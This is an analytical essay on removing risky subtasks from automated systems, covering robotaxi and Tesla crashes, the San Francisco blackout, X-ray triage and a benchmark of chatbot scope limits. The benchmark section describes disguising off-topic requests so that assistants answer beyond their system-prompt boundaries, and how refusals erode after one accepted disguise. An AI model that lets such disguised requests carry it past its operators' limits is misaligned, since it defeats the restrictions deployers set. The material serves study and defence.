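After a similar fatal crash in Florida in 2019, Tesla told the safety board that an operational design domain does not apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where to use it. The driver is legally in charge and separate from the software, so one could argue that Autopilot already had independent enforcement. But Autopilot needs an attentive driver on roads with junctions because it may not handle crossing traffic, and a driver who has stopped paying attention is also unlikely to notice that the road has changed. The limit and the supervision both depended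 on the driver's attention, so they could fail together. In the 2016 crash, the driver's hands had been on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on.

Since then Tesla has mostly changed how it warns and monitors drivers. In December 2023 it recalled about two million cars in the United States to add alerts and stricter checks on whether the driver was paying attention. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall was enough. Tesla also renamed its more advanced driver-assistance software from Full Self-Driving to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), after regulators and car experts complained that the original name was misleading.

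NHTSA is investigating that software over a different kind of boundary. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reported that the agency had raised its inquiry to an engineering analysis, which could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars. The inquiry began with crashes in which the software failed to alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility. A rule against driving in thick fog would be harder to enforce than a rule against roads with junctions, because maps don't show where the fog is and the software has to detect that its view has become unreliable.

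Blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads might not reduce crashes overall, because the driver would still be on the road, steering by hand. But a limit that exists only in the manual warns drivers without removing the subtask from the system.

### Getting out safely

Even a well-enforced boundary will sometimes fail, as when a street floods while a self-driving car is on it, or another driver causes a collision. The usual fallback is for the car to stop, preferably out of traffic.

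The worst known failure of this fallback happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over, so the car moved off again and dragged the woman about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and in November the company recalled the software on 950 cars so that they would remain stopped after a similar crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

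Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible, since a car standing in a live lane may cause another. Cruise's engineers had provided this fallback, but its selection depended on the software's assessment of what had just happened, which was most likely to be wrong right after a crash. A better fallback would do little damage even when the system has misidentified why it needs to stop.

Stopping in place is often that exit, but not always. On 18 November 2026, a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street in San Francisco. This was better than driving in, but it blocked one of the few lanes that other cars could still use (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). On a fast road, stopping can be much more dangerous. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deadly collisions involving Teslas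 that were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted from the reports why the cars had stopped, so these may not have been deliberate safety stops, but they still show the danger of stopping in a live lane.

During the November storm, one Waymo passenger spent an hour and a half trying to cross San Francisco while the car pulled over about ten times. The passenger could not reach customer support and guessed that too many others were calling. Waymo has one remote assistance worker for about every 43 cars, which may be enough when cars run into trouble one at a time. But a flood takes much of a city's fleet outside its operational design domain within the same hour, so the exits have to work for hundreds of cars at once.

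According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026), Waymo said it had reduced its fleet in anticipation of the storm, but it did not suspend the service until about 11 a.m., after cars had already got into difficulty. Five days later, it suspended the service before the next storm and so avoided having to get passengers out of a flood. It makes sense to draw the boundary earlier when a system would have trouble getting out of a situation safely.

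Software agents have a similar problem. An agent that halts halfway through updating a payroll may leave half the staff on the old rates. For such tasks, it is safest for the agent to check the boundary before it makes any changes. Otherwise, it needs a way to undo them.

### Boundaries written in words

Developers often restrict a chatbot by describing its purpose in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. They might write that the assistant schedules medical appointments and must decline everything else. The boundary is then a piece of text, and the model that reads it also decides which requests fall outside the boundary.

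*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works. The researchers wrote system prompts for 21 single-purpose assistants, including a bank helper, a medical scheduler and a human-resources helper. Each prompt set out the assistant's role, what it could and could not do, rules for resisting manipulation, a standard reply for off-topic requests and worked examples. They gave the prompts to 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and to six closed models.

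Each assistant faced three kinds of question. Fifty were questions that three human annotators agreed were within its purpose. Another 3,351 were plainly off-topic exam questions. The last set contained the same exam questions after another language model had rewritten them to look like the assistant's normal work. For example, a physics problem might be rewritten as a patient's question about an appointment.

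The overall score is the harmonic mean of two percentages:

score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

A is the share of proper questions that the model accepts, and R is its refusal rate on off-topic questions, averaged over the plain and disguised sets. A model that answers everything or refuses everything scores zero. Meta's Llama-3.3 accepted 99.6% of proper questions but refused only 37% of off-topic ones on average, for a score of about 54.

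These are some of the results in English, in per cent:

| Model | Accepts proper questions | Refuses plain off-topic questions | Refuses disguised ones | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B), open | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen-3 (235B), open | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 |
| Mistral (24B), open | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 (30B) with reasoning, open | 82.1 | 99.5 | 93.1 | 88.6 |
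| GPT-5, closed | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, closed | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, closed | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |

Most of the open models recognised plain off-topic questions much better than disguised ones. Mistral did fairly well on disguised questions, but partly by refusing too readily, as it also turned away more than a quarter of the questions it should have answered. Reasoning before answering had no consistent effect. It raised the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 65 to 89 but cut the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 72 to 34.

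The best closed models of 2025 were far better than most open ones, and their successors may well be better still. But Claude Opus 4.1 still let through about one disguised question in 21. Lei and colleagues also got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer off-topic requests by disguising them further, and someone who wants to cross the boundary can keep rewording the request.

Once a model has accepted one disguised question, it can become less likely to refuse later questions. In a follow-up with the human-resources helper, the researchers first gave each of five open models a disguised question that it was likely to accept, and then tested it again. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 69% to 3% on disguised questions and from nearly 100% to 53% on plain ones. The other four models also refused fewer disguised questions, though Gemma-3 refused slightly more plain ones.

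The researchers tried two simple fixes, each of which adds a sentence or so after the user's message. One tells the model to forget the text above and concentrate on its system prompt. The other tells it to reduce the question to its simplest form before responding. The system prompt reminder raised Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised questions from 4% to 85%, while the model still accepted 98% of proper ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller closed model, the same reminder raised refusals from 37% to 94%, but acceptance of proper questions fell from 97% to 57%. Few companies would pay for an assistant that rejects about four in ten legitimate questions. GPT-5 gained about three points from either fix.

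Lei and colleagues seem to overstate the problem when they argue that an agent which answers a forbidden but harmless question "has fundamentally lost control". A model may answer a stray physics question because it is harmless, and still refuse to reveal someone's salary. A bank therefore can't infer from the failure rates how often its assistant would do something dangerous. The rates do show that a clearly written boundary isn't enough, because the prompts were detailed and the off-topic questions came from exams unrelated to booking appointments. The models would presumably do worse on ambiguous cases, like the doctor's email, which the experiment left out.

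Some engineers want something other than the language model to decide whether an agent is inside its boundary. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, sketch a design in which one layer checks the agent's plan against its instructions and policies, a second checks whether the world is in a state where the agent may act, and a third controls the action as it happens. The second layer holds the operational design domain, which covers physical surroundings, what the sensors can perceive, the time and who is present, permissions, and social rules such as privacy. In their example, a care robot has to visit three rooms, but one is closed for a clinical procedure, so the layer blocks that visit whatever the language model has planned. When conditions are outside the domain, the layer restricts the plan or calls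 for a person to take over.

If each of the three layers has at least a 99% chance of working, the chance that all three work is at least 1 − (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01), or 97%, even if their failures are related. Nobody yet knows how to establish the 99%, and Bensalem and colleagues list estimating such figures from real use among their open problems. The second layer's yes-or-no verdict also depends on the accuracy of its estimate of the world. If the robot's sensors put it in the wrong corridor, the layer will consistently apply the wrong rule.

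This kind of separation suits boundaries that software can check without interpreting language, such as a closed room or a tool that the agent may not call. It helps less when the forbidden subtask consists of writing text. A chatbot generates medical advice and appointment times in the same way, so the developer has no separate function to delete. The developer would need a filter that reads each request and decides what it is really about. That filter would probably be another language model, which the same disguised requests could fool.

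## When removal lowers total risk

The total risk of a job is the sum of the risks of its subtasks:

total risk = (e₁ × p₁ × s₁) + (e₂ × p₂ × s₂) + …

Here e is a subtask's exposure, p its chance of failure each time, and s the average harm from a failure. Removing a subtask sets its term to zero. But customers usually still want what the subtask did, so another term appears or grows when, for example, a person sends the email or the car takes a longer route. Removal lowers total risk only if the term that disappears is larger than what replaces it.

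### A chain of ten steps

Suppose an AI agent pays invoices in ten steps, and the job fails if any step fails. Nine steps succeed 99.9% of the time. The other, matching the invoice to the right supplier, succeeds only 95% of the time. If the steps fail independently, the chance that the job succeeds is the product of the ten success rates.

| Arrangement | Chance that the job fails | Result |
|---|---|---|
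| The agent does all ten steps | 1 − 0.999⁹ × 0.95 | 5.9% |
| Nobody does the weak step | 1 − 0.999⁹ | 0.9% |
| A person does the weak step, with 99% success | 1 − 0.999⁹ × 0.99 | 1.9% |

The 0.9% figure applies only if the company can manage without matching invoices to suppliers, which it probably can't. A drop from 5.9% to 1.9% is more realistic, but it depends on how accurately a person does the matching. Someone who is right less than 95% of the time makes things worse, and a person who checks hundreds of invoices a day may not stay at 99%.

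The calculation also treats all failures as equally bad. Suppose a mismatched supplier costs $20 to fix, while a failure in the payment step, which is one of the reliable ones, costs $50,000. Failures in the weak step then cost an average of $1 per job (0.05 × $20) and payment failures cost $50 (0.001 × $50,000), so a developer who looked only at success rates would remove the wrong step.

The benefit of removing a step also depends on whether the steps fail independently. A badly scanned invoice may cause several steps to fail, and removing one of them doesn't save a job that would still fail at another.

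### Cruise's left turns

Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors later closed, once removed a subtask, the unprotected left turn, and published a figure for how often it had gone wrong. On 3 June 2022, one of its driverless cars in San Francisco began such a turn, crossing oncoming traffic without a green arrow. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), another car was approaching at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane meant for buses and right turns. Cruise's software predicted that the other car would turn right into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard to avoid a head-on collision. The other driver instead went straight on and hit the rear right side of the Cruise car, which had stopped in the junction. Two people were injured, according to Shepardson's *GM startup Cruise recalls and revises self-driving software after crash* (2022). The police put most of the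 blame on the other driver, for speeding in a turning lane.

Cruise disabled unprotected left turns across its fleet and shrank its service area. KVIA, a Texas television station, noted that Cruise did not disclose exactly when it made these changes. Cruise updated the software on 6 July and then gradually brought the turns back.

Cruise reported only one such crash in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns, which is too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the 95% interval around one observed crash runs from 0.025 to 5.57 expected crashes. There would be a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one crash at the lower limit, and the same chance of seeing no more than one at the upper limit. Dividing these limits by 123,560 turns gives a true rate between one crash in 4.9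 million turns and one in 22,000.

The highest plausible rate is therefore about 220 times the lowest. Ten crashes would narrow the range to about fourfold, but at the observed rate that would take 1.2 million turns. The rate also covers only crashes like the one described in the filing, in which the car braked mid-turn after mispredicting another driver. Other kinds of left-turn crashes would add to it.

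A car that can't turn left across traffic has to take another route, perhaps making three right turns or continuing to a junction with a green arrow. To conclude that removing the turn lowered total risk, Cruise would have needed to know how much farther its cars drove, how many extra junctions and pedestrian crossings they passed, and how often and how badly they crashed there, none of which is in the recall filing.

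A rough calculation shows how much depends on these unknowns. The detour cancels the benefit when

extra miles × crashes per mile = crashes per left turn

The filing doesn't include Cruise's crash rate per mile, so this estimate uses a human rate instead. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that human drivers in four urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles away from freeways. At that rate, the observed left-turn risk equals the risk of driving about two extra miles. But the interval for the left-turn rate is wide enough that the break-even detour could be anywhere from 80 metres to 11 miles. The published data therefore don't show whether driving round the block instead of turning left would have made Cruise's passengers safer or less safe.

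The detour probably leads to less severe crashes. Teoh and colleagues read reports of crashes involving highly automated cars and judged whether an ordinary driver would have reported each one to the police. Their answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 26 of 36 crashes in which one car hit the side of another at a right angle, but for only 53 of 262 front-to-rear crashes. A slightly higher chance of a minor front-to-rear crash may be worth accepting to avoid a side-on collision.

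Statistics on crash types alone can't settle the question. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) usefully separates turns across oncoming traffic from other turns, but it compares the mix of crash types without accounting for miles driven. Left-turn crashes can make up a growing share of a fleet's crashes because the fleet has become better at avoiding other kinds.

Waymo publishes enough data to calculate an upper limit on the safety benefit of a similar removal for its own cars, which do make unprotected left turns. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had been in roughly 180 crashes that injured someone. Of these, 15 were collisions with other vehicles at intersections. Even if all 15 involved left turns and a ban would have prevented every one, about 8% more driving at the fleet's average risk would have cancelled the benefit.

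In June 2022, by contrast, Cruise had one crash, a fault it did not yet understand and only 80 cars to reroute. Stopping the turns while it investigated seems to me a sensible precaution, but nobody has shown that it lowered total risk.

### Declining the hard cases

Cruise removed left turns for every car. A developer can also let the system decide case by case, performing the subtask when it is confident and declining when it isn't. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for doing this. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error has one fixed cost and declining has another. The system should then decline whenever

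chance of being wrong > cost of declining ÷ cost of an error

If an error costs $1,000 and passing the case to a person costs $50, the system should answer only when its chance of being wrong is 5% or less. Chow showed that no other rule gives fewer errors for the same number of declined cases.

Coverage is the share of cases that the system handles itself, and the error rate on accepted cases is the share of those that it gets wrong. Lowering the threshold usually reduces both. For example, if 800 of 1,000 cases are easy, with a 1% error rate, and 200 are hard, with a 20% error rate, a system that answers them all makes 48 errors. If it declines the hard cases, its coverage drops to 80% and it makes 8 errors, which lowers its error rate on accepted cases from 4.8% to 1%.

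The 200 declined cases still need answers. If a person gets 10% of them wrong, the total is 28 errors, which is an improvement. If the person gets 25% wrong, the total rises to 58, and the system should have answered them. Developers often advertise the 1% error rate, although errors on the declined cases also affect patients or customers.

Chow's rule also assumes that the system can accurately estimate its own chance of being wrong. A model that assigns 99% confidence to answers that are right 80% of the time will accept cases it should decline. If its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, declining cases reduces coverage without changing the error rate.

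### Reporting only the normal X-rays

Some hospitals may soon use this approach for chest X-rays. Software would report the films it judged normal without human input, and radiologists would read the rest. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* argues for this in the United Kingdom, which has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs and an estimated 330,000 X-rays that have waited more than 30 days for a report. Clinicians could still ask a radiologist to review any film.

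In *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, one such product flagged 62 of 64 abnormal films and recognised 346 of 458 normal ones. The paper also cites a Danish study of similar software, in which only about 28% of the films were normal. The last two rows of the table follow from the published figures.

| | Evaluation of 522 films | Danish study |
|---|---|---|
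| Films that were abnormal | 12% | about 72% |
| Abnormal films that the software flagged | 96.9% | 99.1% |
| Normal films that it cleared | 75.5% | 28.0% |
| Coverage (all films that it cleared) | 67% | about 8.5% |
| Cleared films that were in fact abnormal | 0.6% | about 7.6% |

In the evaluation of 522 films, the software would have spared radiologists two-thirds of the work and missed two abnormal films. That is promising, but only 64 of the films were abnormal, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 11%. We also can't tell from the counts whether the two missed films showed something trivial, such as an old rib fracture, or an early cancer.

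The Danish software caught a larger share of abnormal films, yet a film it cleared was about 13 times as likely to be abnormal. This is mainly because the patients came from emergency departments, wards and clinics, and most had something visible on their X-rays, so the software had few normal films to clear.

The error rate on accepted cases can therefore vary widely even with the same software. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports that between 1% and 20% of chest X-rays show disease, depending on the study. With the detection rates from the 522 films, about one cleared film in 2,400 would be abnormal if 1% of X-rays showed disease, and about one in 98 if 20% did. A hospital can't assume that an error rate measured at another hospital will apply to its own X-rays.

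When a finding is rare, software can miss most cases even though nearly all its negative results are correct. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* tested software on emergency patients and reported a sensitivity of only 33.3% for lung nodules, but 98.9% of the negative results were correct. Only 2.55% of the patients had a nodule, so a program that never reported one would have been right more than 97% of the time.

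Whether the software lowers total risk depends on what would otherwise happen to the film. Radiologists miss things too, and they may miss more when nearly every film they read is normal. A correct report that arrives after six weeks can do more harm than a prompt one with a small chance of error. A hospital with no backlog has less to gain from the software, so it should demand a lower miss rate.

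### Matching the human drivers

A system that does only the easier part of a job will tend to look better than people who do all of it. A fair comparison needs a matched benchmark, meaning the record of people doing the same work in the same conditions. For robotaxis, the obvious conditions to match are roads, places and times.

Restricting a system's scope sometimes makes it look worse than it is. Human drivers generally crash less often per mile on freeways than on city streets, so a benchmark that includes their freeway miles is unfair to a robotaxi confined to city streets. Teoh and colleagues excluded freeway driving from the human data, including the 22% of human crashes that happened on freeways, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period.

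Location can matter even more. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown, for an average of 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown has three crashes per million miles. Humans with the same mix of driving would have 5.2, so the fleet's crash rate is 42% lower than theirs, even though it is 7% higher than the human average.

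Waymo makes this adjustment with a method from *Dynamic Benchmarks* (2024), by Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, who all worked for the company. The method weights the human crash rate in each area by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Teoh and colleagues instead used the whole urban area, which for San Francisco includes Oakland, although Waymo drove mainly in the city itself.

The two approaches produce very different human drivers:

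| Injury crashes per million miles, San Francisco | Waymo cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 2022–2024 | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% lower |
| Waymo, through June 2026 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |

Waymo's human benchmark is more than five times as high. Part of the gap comes from an adjustment for the roughly 32% of injury crashes never reported to police, which raises the human rate by nearly half. Much of the rest probably comes from its focus on dense parts of the city, where crashes are more common. The Waymo rates also differ because the company counts any crash with an alleged injury, while Teoh and colleagues left out incidents they thought an ordinary driver would not report.

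Matching by location is right in principle, and comparing it with the wider urban area probably makes Waymo look worse in San Francisco than it should. But Waymo's own researchers chose this adjustment, which has a large effect on the company's results. It helps that Waymo publishes the data needed to check the adjustment, and that the independent study also found a large reduction.

### What the crash studies found

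Teoh and colleagues counted 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles across San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher than the human rate, based on two crashes.

In Waymo's larger dataset, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average drivers would have had over the same distance. In a September 2026 announcement, Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people avoided injury. That number is an estimate of how many injury crashes were avoided, assuming at least one person would have been injured in each.

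Insurance claims, which do not rely on police reports, support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers in general. The reduction was still 90% when compared with people driving recent models with modern driver assistance, so better cars explain little of the difference.

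The Waymo and human crashes still differ in speed limit and time of day. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, and none of Waymo's happened on roads with limits above 45 mph. Without mileage for each speed limit, nobody can tell how much of the 68% comes from slower streets. Time of day may bias the comparison against Waymo. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues note in *Do time of day and day of week matter* that human crash risk is higher at night, especially at weekends. Waymo had 41% of its crashes in the dark, compared with 27% for humans. Its published benchmark does not yet adjust for time of day.

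Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. The IIHS researchers had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, discard about a quarter of those, and then judge from often vague descriptions which of the remaining 736 an ordinary driver would have reported. They kept 22%. Errors in that judgement could be fairly large without erasing a 68% difference, but they could easily change the result for a single city.

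The human benchmark also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues defend this as a comparison with how people actually drive, but acknowledge that beating the average doesn't make a robotaxi "safe". The average is too easy a standard for a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober professional driver. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used a more demanding benchmark, human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, but Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles by then.

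In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved a Waymo car with nobody inside, so its injury figures may be lower partly because there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is in its car, fell by about as much as injuries did. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the result.

Robotaxis also add traffic when they drive empty between passengers. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 18% of the human rate, so about 5.6 Waymo miles carry the risk of one human-driven mile. A robotaxi that replaces a human-driven trip can therefore drive several empty miles for each passenger mile and still reduce injury crashes. A ride that replaces a walk or a bus trip does not offset its crash risk this way, because it takes no human-driven car off the road. Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before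 its service increased crashes, but this figure is miscalculated.

Deaths are too rare for a useful comparison so far. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes, but at the human rate, 50 million miles would produce only about one. Crash rates also leave out problems that don't involve a crash, such as a passenger being stranded by a flood. Yarin and Anand, who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, argue in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (2026) that preventing crashes and keeping riders safe are different disciplines.

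### The missing freeway figure

None of these studies can show whether Waymo lowered total risk by removing freeway driving. Waymo limits its published comparison to city streets because it has driven too few miles on freeways.

Suppose a trip to the airport is 10 miles by freeway and 12 miles by city streets. At the city-street rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a million trips by city streets would produce about eight injury crashes. Keeping Waymo off the freeway would reduce injury crashes only if its freeway rate were above 0.8 per million miles. Because freeway crashes happen at higher speeds, a somewhat lower rate might still justify the removal.

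A passenger who hires a human driver instead of taking the robotaxi will probably travel by freeway. The comparison should then use that driver's risk instead of Waymo's record on city streets.

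## Who does the work that the system no longer does

Removing a subtask sometimes makes the work disappear. If an AI office assistant stops emailing a weekly summary that nobody read, nobody has to send it instead. More often the work moves to the company's remote staff, the user, bystanders or public services such as the fire department, and the developer may not have asked any of them to take it on.

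### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic account of what happens to people who inherit such work in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about process industries such as chemical plants. Designers there often saw the human operator as unreliable and tried to automate the job away, but the operator kept whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator could be left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", with little thought given to helping anyone do them.

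The operator now had to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed. Taking over is harder for someone who rarely does it. An experienced operator moves a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After years of watching the automation, an expert may perform like a beginner. Operators also usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

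People who take over a task from the system also start without context. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to respond quickly to an alarm can't do that.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators may therefore need the most training for the most successful systems, which seldom require them to step in.

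Bainbridge's paper argues from a handful of earlier studies and doesn't measure how much worse people get at the work. It applies to removal because a developer who removes a hard subtask deliberately divides the work the same way, so the system keeps what it does well and people get the rest. But people may find the rest easy. Any competent driver, for example, can cross a junction where the traffic light has failed. The difficulty may then be how many people are available and how fast they can respond, as Waymo found in San Francisco.

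### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, Fortune reported. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Mobile phone networks failed too, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo's cars treat a traffic light that has gone dark as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Sometimes a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can proceed and waits at the junction for the answer, so the staff make part of the decision.

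Waymo (2026) said in a filing to California's utilities regulator that its cars had encountered unlit traffic signals from about noon without notable problems. At about 5 p.m. the requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume and the answers slowed. Some cars stood at junctions with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle of the junction. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and hurried to park its cars or call them back to depots. Most of the service resumed the next day.

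The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The filing lists 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. One car could stop several times, so some later accounts were wrong to report 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The count also includes stops caused by ordinary traffic. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a company spokesperson said that Waymo's roadside crews or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and first responders had moved two.

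City officials described the evening differently at a hearing in March 2026. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the emergency management department, complained that first responders had become "default roadside assistance". She said that dispatchers had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one of them had spent 53 minutes on hold. The Voice of San Francisco reported that the mayor got through quickly by contacting executives. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

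Other drivers also did some of the work. One resident told Fortune that an Uber driver had to swerve between five Waymos to reach him. The 7,000 successful crossings don't make up for a late ambulance. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first refused to tell the regulator how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo published the number of stops three weeks later.

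Waymo said it had set up the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment", and that they had worked in smaller outages. This is plausible, because when a company has a few dozen cars, a check takes a few seconds and might prevent a crash. Waymo kept the checks as its fleet grew to hundreds of cars in one city.

### Why the queue collapsed

A handover can work well every day and then fail completely. Suppose a company has 300 robotaxis and seven remote staff on duty, about the same ratio as Waymo's. If each request takes one minute to answer on average, the staff can answer seven a minute.

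On a normal day each car sends a request every two hours, so the fleet sends 2.5 a minute. If requests arrive independently and answering times follow an exponential distribution, as queueing theory usually assumes, only about 1.5% of requests have to wait for a free member of staff, and those wait 13 seconds on average. The company might reasonably think it has too many staff.

Then the power fails, and 200 of the cars need a check after every five minutes of driving. Without delays they would send about 33 requests a minute. The staff can answer only seven, so the queue grows until most of the cars are in it. Even if the other 100 cars need nothing, each car in the blackout now gets an answer only once every

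200 ÷ 7 ≈ 29 minutes

It drives for five of those minutes and stands at a junction for the other 24.

To keep up, the company would need at least 34 staff, nearly five times as many, for an event that may happen once a year. Alternatively, it could have the cars send requests at only one dark signal in ten. That would be about four requests a minute, which seven people can handle.

Records from normal days would not show the problem, because 200 cars would almost never need help within the same few minutes by coincidence. The staffing plan is based on the assumption that requests are unrelated, but during a power cut they all have the same cause.

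A shortage of staff may not fully explain Waymo's case. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a check and had happened in the two hours before the shutdown, remote staff would have received about 58 requests a minute. Two months later, Waymo (2026) reported having about 70 remote staff on duty. That many people could have kept up if each check took less than 72 seconds and no other city needed them. In reality, many crossings needed no check. The estimate is rough because fewer people may have been on duty that evening and the 7,000 excludes cars that never got across.

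Still, it fits a suggestion by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Smith had seen robotaxi companies use poor systems to sort and assign requests, which could cause spiralling delays beyond those caused by a lack of staff. In images from the outage, some robotaxis were blocking others. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, they may clear a car that can't move because the one in front is still waiting. Waymo has since told the city that it now uses a kind of triage.

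### What critics wanted and what Waymo changed

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving safety, told Fortune that the cars' software didn't seem to be at fault. He called the incident an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble.

Waymo told the city that it had wanted passengers to reach their destinations. Its staff had also relied on the utility's overly optimistic estimates of when power would return. Suspending the service when the first lights went out would have ended nearly five hours of useful rides on a day when some train stations had closed. But Waymo waited too long when it kept the service running for 55 minutes after the surge began. A rule that stops new trips when the queue reaches a certain length would have avoided suspending the service too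 early or too late.

According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, also wanted companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. That makes sense, because several hundred stranded cars can block a city's ambulances, while ten are a nuisance. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Cummings wanted the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

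More remote staff wouldn't help if an earthquake brought down the mobile network, since the cars couldn't contact them. Smith therefore puts more weight on what a car does while it waits. A car that simply pauses in a live lane arguably belongs in SAE's level 3, which needs a person ready to take over, rather than level 4, which doesn't.

Waymo's main changes reduced the number of requests to remote assistance and gave the decision about dark signals back to the car. An alert now warns staff when questions about dark signals suddenly increase. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which informs cars there that an outage has turned off the lights. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Waymo product director Chinmay Jain as saying that cars in such an outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

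Whether this is safe depends on how often remote staff used to reject the car's plan. If they almost always confirmed it, dropping the check adds very little risk. If they stopped one car in a hundred from pulling out into traffic, Waymo may now have fewer blocked junctions but more crashes. Outsiders can't tell, because all seven companies questioned for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. Remote staff make mistakes too, and one Waymo illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from them.

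The change also covers only blackouts, which are just one cause that can affect many cars at once. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked San Francisco traffic on 4 July 2026. Knowing about a blackout would not have helped then, or when streets flooded in November.

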